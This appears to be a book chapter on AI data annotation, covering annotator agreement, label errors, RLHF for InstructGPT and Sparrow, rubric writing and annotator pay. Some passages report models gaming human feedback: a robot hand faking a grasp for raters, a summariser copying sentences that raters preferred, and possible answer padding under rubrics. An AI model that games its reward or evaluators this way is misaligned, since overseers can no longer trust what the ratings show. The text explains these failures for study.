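If shirts had been less common, the same number of disagreements would have given a higher kappa. Suppose both annotators say "yes" on 40 images, both say "no" on another 40, and they disagree on the other 20, with each saying "yes" on half of those. Raw agreement is still 80 percent, but chance agreement is now only 50 percent, so kappa rises to 0.6. If they instead both say "yes" on 90 images and disagree on the remaining ten, again split evenly, they agree 90 percent of the time but kappa is slightly below zero.

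For this reason, no single value of kappa separates good labels from bad ones. Looking at where the annotators disagree is often more useful. In the first example, Ana and Ben both said "yes" to 70 of the 90 images that at least one of them labelled "yes", but both said "no" to only ten of the 30 that at least one labelled "no". They mostly agree on what a shirt is but not on what to leave out, so the developer should look at the 20 images they disagreed on before changing anything else.

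Kappa also measures only agreement, not accuracy. If Ana and Ben misread the mirror rule in the same way, their kappa doesn't change. A small check is also weak evidence that annotators agree consistently. Two of Laux's researchers labelled 20 of the entrances and agreed on every one, but two people who disagree on one image in 20 over the long run would still agree on all 20 about 36 percent of the time.

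### Votes and gold questions

A common remedy for disagreement is to have several people label each item and keep the majority's answer. If annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 90 percent of the time with three annotators and 94 percent with five. But five votes cost five times as much as one. ImageNet's developers saved money by collecting extra votes only when the first few votes on a picture left doubt about its label.

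Majority voting works badly when most annotators make the same mistake. Suppose the client counts a ramp without a handrail as a barrier, but only 40 percent of people who have not read the handrail rule would label it that way. Three voters would reach the client's answer 35 percent of the time, and five would reach it only 32 percent of the time. Adding more voters makes the wrong label more likely and also makes it look more trustworthy.

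Clients check annotators' accuracy with gold questions, which are items whose answers the client already knows. These are mixed in with the real work so that annotators can't tell them apart. An annotator who gets too many wrong may lose the task, the pay or access to the site.

A short check, like the one used to award the bonus in Laux's experiment, is a rough measure of accuracy. Participants needed eight correct answers out of ten. Someone guessing at random would pass about 5 percent of the time, so the test screens out most people who make no effort. But someone who labels 75 percent of images correctly would pass 53 percent of the time, and someone who labels 85 percent correctly would still fail 18 percent of the time. With 100 gold questions and the same 80 percent threshold, the first annotator's chance of passing would fall to about 15 percent and the second's would rise above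 90 percent. However, each gold question takes time that annotators could have spent labelling something new.

Gold questions also work only if their answers are correct. Dzieza got the magazine question wrong because he applied the written rule literally, and someone who had paid less attention might have passed. On Remotasks, a wrong guess could get an annotator banned from a project. If many careful annotators fail the same gold question, the client should suspect a fault in the question or the rule behind it.

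### Errors in well-known datasets

Even famous datasets contain wrong labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used models to find suspicious labels, then had people on Mechanical Turk check those items. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong, and at least 6 percent in the 50,000 ImageNet pictures that researchers use for testing. The true rates may be higher because nobody rechecked the items that the models had not flagged.

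Yet Deng and his colleagues had found that 99.7 percent of ImageNet's pictures were labelled correctly. The results may differ partly because the two groups asked different questions. Deng's checkers judged whether a picture belonged in its category, while Northcutt's reviewers saw two possible labels and could choose either one, both or neither. A photograph of a keyboard on a desk, labelled "desk", would pass Deng's check, but Northcutt's reviewers might decide that "keyboard" is just as good. Northcutt and colleagues counted such cases as label errors, along with pictures on which the reviewers could not agree. The annotators had not necessarily done anything wrong, because the mistake was to assume that each picture has exactly one correct label.

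Some of the missing objects that Penquitt and colleagues counted raise the same difficulty, because the original rules had told annotators to skip them. An error rate depends on the guideline used to judge the labels, so a different guideline produces a different rate from the same labels.

Laux and colleagues point out that developers often choose between models by their test scores. When the leading models are only a percentage point or two apart, wrong labels on a few percent of the test set can change which one scores highest.

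### Three reasons to disagree

A developer who looks through the 20 images on which Ana and Ben disagreed may find several explanations, which call for different responses.

Some disagreements are slips, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button but would give the other answer if she saw the image again. Slips are scattered across all kinds of items, so extra votes remove most of them. Gold questions, which have known answers, identify the people who make too many.

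Other disagreements come from an unclear rule. The clothing guide caused some of these, and Dzieza found another example in a task where annotators had to label people directing traffic. The rule didn't make clear whether to include traffic directors eating lunch on the pavement. One annotator might reason that they are still traffic directors, and another that they are not directing anything. Both would give the same answer again the next day, and both could defend it from the text. Voting would only show which reading is more popular. The client has to decide, and the right decision depends on what the labels are for. Annotators can leave out someone eating lunch if the labels will train a car to obey traffic directors' signals, but not if they will train software to recognise uniforms.

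Annotators could often work this out if they knew what the client was building, but confidentiality usually prevents that, and many give up. Victor, the Kenyan annotator, told Dzieza that everyone knew to stay away from the traffic-director task because it was too tricky and paid badly. A confusing guideline can therefore drive away a client's most experienced annotators, who know which tasks to avoid.

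The third group consists of items on which reasonable people differ even when they understand the rule and look carefully, such as whether a shirt is red with white stripes or white with red stripes, or what colour leopard print is. The client can force agreement with another rule, for example by telling annotators to name the colour that covers the largest area. This will raise kappa, but the label will then record only which colour covers the most area, and a customer who searches for a red shirt may still not find the one they had in mind.

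Forcing annotators to agree does no harm where people need a shared convention more than they need the perfect one. Laux and colleagues argue that building entrances are such a case, since a building code has to set a limit. Even there, a strong person in a light wheelchair may get over a 3-centimetre step that stops someone else, so whether an entrance is "accessible without help" depends on the person. Laux and colleagues also accept that rules do damage where a variety of views is valuable, and that experts such as doctors may do better with a standard that lets them use their knowledge.

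Google distinguishes questions that have a single correct answer, such as "What is Starbucks' stock price?", from those that don't, such as "Should I invest in Starbucks stock?" For ambiguous searches, a result can get a high rating if it serves any reasonable meaning well, so raters do not have to agree on which meaning is right.

Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. If six out of ten people call a shirt red, the developer can train the model towards a probability of 0.6 instead of 1. In *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 50 judgements for each of 10,000 small pictures. Models trained on the full spread of answers performed better on unfamiliar pictures than models trained on one label each. The drawback is the price of 50 judgements per picture.

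An output of 0.5 for the reflected blouse was a fault, because the annotators had no doubt about what they were looking at and lacked only a rule. For the striped shirt, 0.6 is useful information about how people see it. A developer cannot tell these two situations apart from the numbers alone. Someone has to look at the disputed items and ask the annotators why they answered as they did, which is difficult when they work alone, through a vendor, for a client whose name they do not know. It is harder still when the item is a chatbot's answer, because much of the disagreement is about what a good answer is.

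## Rating, writing and grading for chatbots

A chatbot can answer the same question well in thousands of ways, so developers pay annotators to write good answers and compare the ones a model produces, rather than collect a single correct label as they can for a photograph of a shirt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Other developers have used versions of the same procedure.

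### From predicting text to following instructions

OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model that had learned from internet text to predict what comes next. Such a model does not reliably do what people ask, because the text that follows a request on a web page is often not a helpful reply. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, chose them with a screening test, and trained the model in three steps:

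1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, the requests that people type into a chatbot, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote some of the prompts too, because few customers were sending GPT-3 instructions at the time.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a contractor would prefer.
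3. The first model answered some 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. The training procedure then adjusted the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person rated anything at this stage.

Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ranking saves time because a contractor reads the prompt only once, and a single ranking contains many pairs to learn from: six for four answers and 36 for nine.

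In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

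The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the answer's score. A formula converts the scores of two answers, rA and rB, into the chance that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 ÷ 1.37 is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose A 73 percent of the time. Equal scores would give 50 percent, and a gap of 2 would give 88 percent.

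Each time a rater makes a choice, the training procedure changes the reward model's parameters to make that choice more likely, and the change is larger when the model's prediction was further off. In the example, a vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. The gap therefore reflects how divided the raters are. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the two effects balance and the gap stays at 1. If only 60 choose A, the gap shrinks to about 0.4.

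Developers rarely collect 100 ratings of one pair, so the reward model must estimate the gap from ratings of similar pairs. The model Ouyang and colleagues tested correctly predicted a contractor's choice about 72 percent of the time, close to the rate at which two contractors agreed with each other, about 73 percent. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent for contractors whose ratings were not used to train it.

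A reward model can be badly wrong about text unlike anything the raters saw. If the chatbot produces strange text that happens to score highly, training will make it produce more of it. OpenAI therefore subtracts a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the chatbot's answers become less typical of the model from the first step.

An accident during an earlier OpenAI project shows how strongly raters' scores affect a model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever raters liked least. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop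 a run, as Toyota's assembly workers can stop the line by pulling a cord.

### Anna and Sparrow

The woman in Texas who trained DeepMind's Sparrow, whom Dzieza calls Anna, talked with it about science-fiction novels, mathematical paradoxes, children's riddles and television. Some days she ran out of things to ask, so she kept a notebook with about two pages of topics, which she hoped would last her seven hours.

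Sparrow gave two responses to each message, and Anna chose the better one. She judged whether the responses were accurate, helpful and harmless, and checked that Sparrow wasn't giving medical or financial advice or pretending to be human. These aims can conflict, since a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb is more helpful than one that refuses to answer anything, but also more dangerous. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a contractor could rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages.

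Anna often had to decide which of two bad answers was better and explain why in writing, even if both were "absolutely, ridiculously wrong".

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so scores of −7 and −8 give the same prediction as 3 and 2. A reward model can therefore learn from Anna's choice which answer is better, but not that both are bad. She could make up for this by writing a better answer herself, which she did about half the time.

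*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes another remedy that DeepMind used for Sparrow. Raters could mark all the answers in a comparison as poor, and training then pushed their scores below zero. The researchers also added a random answer from another conversation to each comparison, which taught the reward model to give off-topic replies low scores. The raters were British residents with university degrees, so Anna's instructions may have been different.

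In a second job, the British raters received one of Sparrow's rules, such as not making assumptions about the user, and tried to steer the conversation so that Sparrow would break it. Some felt bad about what they had typed and left comments saying they didn't believe it. The researchers then changed the instructions to say they understood this.

### How often raters agree

People who compare chatbot answers agree much less often than the two annotators who labelled the same Cityscapes street scenes. Those annotators agreed on 96 percent of the pixels, though most of those pixels lie well inside a road or a building, where it is hard to go wrong.

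Dzieza writes that OpenAI researchers agreed with each other only 60 percent of the time on whether a summary was good. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers were choosing the best of four texts, so random guesses would have matched 25 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent expected for a yes-or-no judgment. The researchers agreed with Scale AI's annotators less often, 46 percent of the time on summaries and 38 percent when picking the most positive continuation of a text.

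A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave annotators detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. This time annotators compared two summaries, so two people guessing would agree 50 percent of the time. The table's last column corrects for the number of options in the same way as Cohen's kappa, assuming that guessers pick each option equally often.

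| Study | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with annotators, on summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
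| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.45 |
| Glaese and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 3 | 67% | 0.51 |

The annotators' agreement with the researchers nearly doubled after correction, while the researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed. The tasks were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better guidance taught annotators what the researchers wanted without resolving the researchers' own disagreements.

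Ziegler and colleagues explain why careful raters disagree. A rater may see clearly that one summary contains an error and another omits an important point, but still has to decide which fault is worse. Drawing a box around a car involves no such trade-off. DeepMind's researchers meet weekly to rate answers themselves and discuss the ambiguous ones. Dzieza reports that four of them once debated whether Sparrow had assumed the gender of a user who wanted relationship advice.

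Raters tend to agree more when the questions are more specific. Glaese and colleagues had pairs of raters check about 1,000 conversations with the chatbot Sparrow for broken rules. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.37 on whether Sparrow had said anything harmful in general and 0.53 on whether it had broken any of a list of specific rules, such as not making threats. But the general question also revealed at least 19 conversations in which Sparrow did harm that no specific rule covered, for example by endorsing theft or failing to warn a user who seemed to be the target of grooming.

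### Emotions in Reddit comments

Raters sometimes disagree simply because one of them does not understand the text. For the GoEmotions dataset, Google asked people to say which of 27 emotions, if any, the writers of 58,000 Reddit comments were expressing. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) reports that the raters were native English speakers from India who saw each comment without the discussion it belonged to.

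In 2022 the vendor Surge AI asked its own workers, who knew American internet culture, whether the labels on 1,000 of these comments were reasonable. They found serious errors in 308. Google's raters had labelled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance, and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge blames the raters' unfamiliarity with American slang, sarcasm and politics, as well as the lack of context. A comment about someone's "traps" hiding the sun makes sense only to readers who know it comes from a bodybuilding forum, where traps are shoulder muscles.

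Surge sells labelling, so it benefits from making a competitor's labels look bad, and it doesn't report how often its own workers agreed with each other. A neutral reviewer might have found fewer errors. But the labels in the published examples are hard to defend, and with a sample of 1,000, chance alone would move the error rate by only about three percentage points either way.

Google's own data also suggest that the labels are unreliable. Three people rated each comment, and if no two of them chose the same emotion, two more people rated it. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94 percent of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31 percent. If two out of five raters are enough to set the official label, it can be one that most of them did not choose. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski found a comment where this had happened and showed that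 individual raters' choices generally matched the official labels poorly.

Demszky and colleagues defend their choice of raters by citing research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions similarly. But that research was about tone of voice, so it is weak evidence that raters will recognise sarcasm in a written remark.

Majority voting cannot fix misunderstandings that most raters share, and it is even less useful when annotators have to write something. As Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told Dzieza, you cannot ask five people to write a joke and combine their jokes into a majority answer.

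### Answers that only look right

Even raters who agree may reward the wrong thing. When OpenAI and DeepMind used human ratings to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, the hand learned to hover between the object and the raters' viewpoint, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem when they wanted a model to summarise text in its own words, but it learned to copy whole sentences from the original. In its news summaries, 98 percent of the sentences were copies, yet Scale AI's annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84 percent of the time. The annotators had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check and nearly always accurate.

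Sparrow showed its sources beside its answers to make them easier to check, but this didn't always help. When asked about fast sports, it gave a time of 7.88 seconds for swimming 100 metres, several times faster than anyone can swim. In its source, 7.88 was a score out of ten for how much speed the sport involves. A rater who only checked that the number appeared in the source would have missed the error.

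Better models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so developers increasingly need raters who know the subject. By 2023 some annotators were testing code or having technical conversations about science that required hours of research. One of them, whom Dzieza calls Lewis, could not work more than four hours at a stretch without making mistakes. Developers also could not be sure that ratings came from people. A Kenyan annotator said he was having ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria.

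### Rubrics

Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026) reports that by early 2025, people in the industry worried that ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Programming was an exception. A computer can check whether code runs and gives the right output, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. No such test exists for a legal memo or a marketing plan, so AI companies began paying professionals to create one.

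A rubric is a checklist of what a good answer to one prompt must contain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares writing one to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Katya, a former journalist, joined a project at the vendor Mercor where hundreds of people were inventing prompts, writing ideal answers and listing the criteria those answers met. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the results.

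Here is an invented example. A café owner asks a chatbot whether to buy a coffee machine for £6,000 or lease one for £150 a month, and plans to use it for four years. Repairs would cost about £400 a year on a bought machine, but the lease includes them. An accountant might write this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the total cost of leasing as £7,200 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
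| Gives the total cost of buying, with repairs, as £7,600 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Says that buying is cheaper if the machine can later be sold for more than £400 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a clear recommendation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fact about the machine | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 2 | 7 |

Answer A is confident and well written. It recommends buying because £6,000 is less than £7,200, but it leaves out the repairs and claims that the machine will keep half its value. Answer B is plain and recommends leasing because £7,200 is less than £7,600, but it does not mention resale. A hurried rater might prefer A, but B scores five points more on the rubric.

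The developer can use these totals as rewards in training, so answers like B become more likely. If the model later produces an answer that also mentions resale, it gets 10 points, and training favours it over B. Partial credit matters because if only a perfect answer counted, A and B would both fail, and the model would learn nothing from the difference between them.

Once the accountant has written the rubric, the developer can have a person or another model use it to grade any number of answers to that prompt. A preference rating, by contrast, covers only the answers the rater has seen.

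The specific criteria should also make grading more consistent, as Sparrow's rules did. But someone still has to make difficult judgements, such as giving resale three points and a clear recommendation only one, and another accountant might disagree. A rubric can also miss things, as Sparrow's rules did. This one doesn't penalise length, so an answer with the right figures and nine pages of padding could still get full marks. A model in training might well learn to pad its answers, just as Ziegler's model learned to copy.

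### Experts who try to make the model fail

Rubric writing has split into several jobs. Some people write rubrics, some grade them, and others write a "golden output", the ideal answer to a prompt, or a "reasoning trace", an explanation of each step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. The model can then imitate the steps as well as the answer.

Developers sometimes want rubrics only for "stumpers", the annotators' term for prompts that the model gets wrong. If the model already gets full marks every time, all its answers earn the same reward, so there are no better answers for training to reinforce. Stumpers are hard to write because a model's weaknesses are not where people expect them. It may solve advanced physics problems but tell a passenger to change between train lines that do not meet.

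One retail expert had to write requests for inventory dashboards that would stump a model. When her target time per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for prompts they couldn't answer, then asked another chatbot to make the result sound more human. All the vendors forbid this because they sell verified human expertise.

The experts come from almost every occupation. Recruiters have advertised for chefs, police sergeants, archivists and wildlife-conservation scientists, and one listing was for specialists in the humour of young North American teenagers. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Many took the work because it paid well or because other work had become scarce, though projects could end within days.

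### Simulated companies

Some developers now want models, called agents, that can do office work on their own as well as answer questions. An agent may have to read emails, find the right spreadsheet and write a report, so it needs a mock office to practise in. There is little public information about how people build these offices, and most of the detail here comes from the workers who spoke to Dzieza for *You Could Be Next*.

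For work it calls world-building, Mercor puts lawyers, bankers, consultants or teachers into teams whose members pretend to be colleagues, with their own email accounts, calendars and chat apps. Each team produces a hundred or more documents for an imaginary project, such as a mining company's study of whether to enter the data-centre business. One worker described doing this for several 16-hour days. Another team then uses the slides, meeting notes and forecasts to look for tasks that a model fails at in this simulated company, and writes golden outputs and more detailed rubrics for those tasks.

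Suppose the mining company's slides give one price for electricity, but an email sent two days later gives a higher one. A rubric for the final report could award points for using the later price and for telling the board that the figure has changed. An agent that writes a polished report from the slides alone would lose those points. Such a mistake could be expensive in a real company, and few companies would hand over their private emails for training. A developer can instead simulate a company, then reset it and let the agent try again.

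Nobody outside the industry knows how many of these companies exist. Workers have seen references to a project called "Management Consulting World No. 133", and the number is weak evidence that there may be hundreds.

Much of the older kind of work continues alongside the new. A video editor told The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Futurism, that she had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months. About 5,000 people on another Mercor project tagged what appeared in Instagram videos. Ernest, an online tutor until his employer replaced him with a chatbot, listens to conversations at a tenth of their normal speed and marks to the millisecond when each person starts and stops speaking. He thinks he is helping a chatbot hold more natural conversations, but nobody has told him what the work is for.

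## What annotators are paid

Three different figures can describe an annotator's pay. A piece rate is a payment for each finished task, however long it takes. An advertised hourly rate is what a vendor offers for an hour of paid work. Effective hourly pay spreads the earnings over every hour the job takes up:

effective hourly pay = total earnings ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours)

The unpaid hours go on waiting for tasks, training, entrance tests and work that the client rejects.

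A piece rate is hard to judge without knowing how fast people can do the task. In WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association describes a platform that offered $0.30 for 1,000 tasks. Someone who finished one every second without a break would earn $1.08 an hour. By contrast, one Kenyan annotator told Dzieza that he could use ChatGPT to finish tasks paying $10 in a few minutes.

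Some hourly jobs in practice pay by the task. A worker at the vendor Telus had five minutes to check each YouTube video, and said that if a check took ten, Telus still paid for only five. At $14 an hour, a ten-minute check would therefore pay the equivalent of $7 an hour.

### A survey of American workers

The Telus worker's account comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which is part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $22,620 over a 52-week year.

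That annual figure is based on 52 weeks of work, which many annotators don't get. It also leaves out other income. More than half of the respondents had at least one other job, and the questionnaire asked people with several employers to answer only for the one that took most of their hours.

Two-thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 percent spent more than eight. Only 30 percent said their employer paid for this time. Someone with the median wage and hours earns $435 a week. Eight unpaid hours of waiting would make it a 37-hour week and cut effective pay to about $11.76 an hour. Three unpaid hours would cut it to $13.59, below Missouri's minimum wage of $13.75 at the time.

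Waiting is only part of the unpaid time. Twenty-six percent of respondents said they were paid nothing for training, and 53 percent said they were paid nothing for the tests they took to qualify for work. A former Outlier worker pointed out that people can pass a test and still get no tasks.

Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their effective pay, and 73 percent of them (about 16 people) believed it had been below the minimum wage for some period. People who suspect they are underpaid are more likely to calculate their pay.

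The union tested the questionnaire on its own members. The union and TechEquity then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks, so the respondents are not a random sample. The introduction to the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said the results would support groups trying to build worker power. People with a grievance probably had more reason to take part.

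The sample may also contain too many Google raters, because the union organises them. Telus and GlobalLogic, which both supply raters for Google projects, were among the most common employers. In 2023 the union helped raters win a rise to $14 an hour and a promise of $15 by the end of the year, so the $15 median may largely reflect Google raters' pay.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, who lives in Brighton and started at Outlier on $15 an hour, a few cents above the British minimum wage. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At the full rate, he earned $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, but he may have earned less because Outlier paid a lower rate for overtime.

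John's share of unpaid time was not unusual. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2022 study of platform workers in poorer countries, who averaged 14.8 paid and 7.8 unpaid hours a week, so about a third of their working time was unpaid. Other Outlier workers guessed that their effective pay was about $4 an hour in Portugal, $7 in Germany and less than $5 in the United States. These are individual estimates, and AlgorithmWatch does not show how the workers arrived at them.

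### Pay in other countries

When Remotasks first arrived in Kenya, annotators there earned about $5 to $10 an hour, according to Dzieza. By early 2023 the Kenyans he interviewed earned $1 to $3, while annotators in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 on the same site. Outsourcing firms in Kenya paid similarly low rates. Joe had earned $1.20 an hour at CloudFactory, and a *Time* investigation cited by Stanford Social Innovation Review found that Sama paid as little as $1.32 an hour, after deductions, to people who read violent and abusive text to train ChatGPT.

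*Life After Meta* reports newer figures for Kenya, from a survey by the Data Labelers Association and WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data. In the month before the survey, men earned an average of 26,107 shillings (about $200) from their main platform or employer, and women earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170).

After WageIndicator adjusted for working hours, 94 percent of the women and 72 percent of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, although no legal minimum covers data labelling. The men probably earned more in total but reached the minimum less often because some worked extremely long hours. A few reported 229 paid hours in the month. The women averaged 20 unpaid hours on top of their paid work.

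The minimum wage is a low bar. WageIndicator also calculates a "Living Tariff", which adds expenses such as insurance, internet and electricity to the cost of living, because self-employed workers pay for these themselves. Only two men in ten earned that much, and none of the women did. *Living Wage for Rural Kericho, Kenya* (Global Living Wage Coalition, 2025) puts the living wage there at 34,604 shillings a month. Men averaged 75 percent of that and women 63 percent. The Kericho figure is meant to let a family of five live decently on 1.74 workers' wages. A single person would need less, but living in Nairobi probably costs more than living in the countryside.

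The survey had only 57 responses, so a few people could shift these percentages noticeably. WageIndicator's *Pay survey for data workers in Kenya* reports that the association reached workers through its own channels. The workers also answered at a bad time, shortly after Meta ended its contract with Sama and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs.

Monthly earnings can be misleading when people work part-time, as many data workers in Egypt do. In the survey by Raymond and colleagues, they earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, about 40% of the $147 minimum wage. But they spent only 12.3 hours a week on platforms, and nearly half had another job. They averaged $1.22 an hour, slightly more than the survey report's average of $1.01 for all Egyptian workers. An Egyptian who could get full-time platform work at that rate would earn more than the minimum wage.

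Nearly half of the Egyptian respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, so a minority of higher earners raises the average. Withdrawing earnings also costs money. One worker had to buy a payment card from the post office for 120 Egyptian pounds, or about $2.50, two hours' pay at the average rate. Another 120 respondents used unofficial middlemen in the United Arab Emirates to collect money that platforms owed them.

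The evidence from the Philippines is workers' testimony. Silva cites a 2025 Equal Times article about people who labelled data through Scale AI for Google's self-driving cars. They said they earned less than the minimum wage and had no health insurance or paid leave.

The evidence on Latin America mainly concerns how unreliable the income is. In *From Double to Triple Burden*, Mushro (2025) surveyed 30 annotators in the region and found that 71 percent had two or more jobs. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is small, and it is far from random because Mushro recruited partly through annotators' chat groups. Mushro is affiliated with the vendor Sapien AI, but a vendor has little obvious reason to exaggerate complaints about its own industry.

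The paper gives Venezuela's minimum wage as $2.40 an hour, which is almost certainly a mistake. In early 2025 the legal minimum was 130 bolívares a month, worth about $2.40, so an annotator there could earn many times the minimum wage and still be unable to buy food.

### What experts can earn

In 2023 Scale AI advertised $45 an hour for teaching its clients' models law and $25 for teaching them poetry. By December 2026 some vendors were offering several times as much. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, collects rates from vendors' public job boards, and on 4 December it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table gives the highest and lowest median rates among vendors in each of four fields.

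| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Pay differs between vendors partly because they hire in different countries. Even among roles open to US residents, though, the best-paying vendor typically advertised more than four times as much as the worst-paying for the same kind of work. The widest gap was for experts in law, medicine and finance, with a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners.

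These are advertised rates, so they don't show how much anyone earned. A vendor can offer $150 an hour and then have only three hours of work. The medians also weight every listing equally, so a listing for one heart surgeon counts as much as a listing for 500 general writers.

Mercor reportedly pays its contractors about $4 million a day. That averages about $133 a day, or $930 a week, for each of the 30,000 people who work on its platform each week. AITraining.jobs gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for maths and science roles open to Americans, and at that rate a person would earn $133 in about an hour and a half. Mercor's contractors must therefore average very few hours a day, earn much less than $90 an hour, or some of both. A few people could also be earning thousands of dollars a week while many earn almost nothing.

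An advanced degree does not guarantee expert pay either. One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited biology specialists, then given them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Another PhD holder said, "No matter what we do, we're going to get paid the same."

### Why so much of the work pays badly

The simplest explanation is that far more people can do most annotation tasks than the industry needs at any one time. More than 900,000 freelancers work on Outlier, according to a Reuters figure in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). One of them, in Portugal, told AlgorithmWatch about sometimes getting emails about new tasks at one in the morning and waking up to find the tasks gone.

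Former Scale AI employees told Dzieza that the company adjusted pay in a way similar to surge pricing, based on how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the data. If so, new recruits pushed down everyone's pay, and Joe, who trained 50 Kenyans every two weeks, was unintentionally helping to lower his students' wages.

Scarce skills raise pay. Mushro reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay more than three times as much as recordings of Latin American Spanish, because customers prefer European Spanish.

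But a surplus of workers cannot by itself explain why the same site pays people differently for similar work. Victor doubled his earnings on Remotasks by working as if he were in Malaysia, though his skills had not changed. Scale AI says its economists consider the project, the skills required and the regional cost of living "to ensure fair and competitive compensation". The cost of living partly explains the differences between countries, since $3 buys more in Nairobi than in New York. But it doesn't explain why Kenyan pay fell from between $5 and $10 an hour to between $1 and $3, because the cost of living in Kenya had not dropped nearly that much. The surge pricing that the former employees described fits the fall better.

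Scale AI also told Silva that it has safeguards to keep earnings at or above the local minimum wage, and Appen said it had introduced similar pay rates. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, has assessed four of the 30 vendors on Silva's list. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Scale AI calls parts of Fairwork's assessment too subjective. A minimum-wage guarantee is worth much less if it covers only paid hours, and almost nothing in a country like Venezuela.

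Vendors can also move work to another country more easily than a car maker can, because they have no factory to move. At the end of 2022 Joe's students began finding their task queues empty, and the training camps in Kenya closed soon afterwards. He heard from colleagues abroad that tasks were going to Nepal, India and the Philippines. Annotators who know this can happen have little power to ask for more money.

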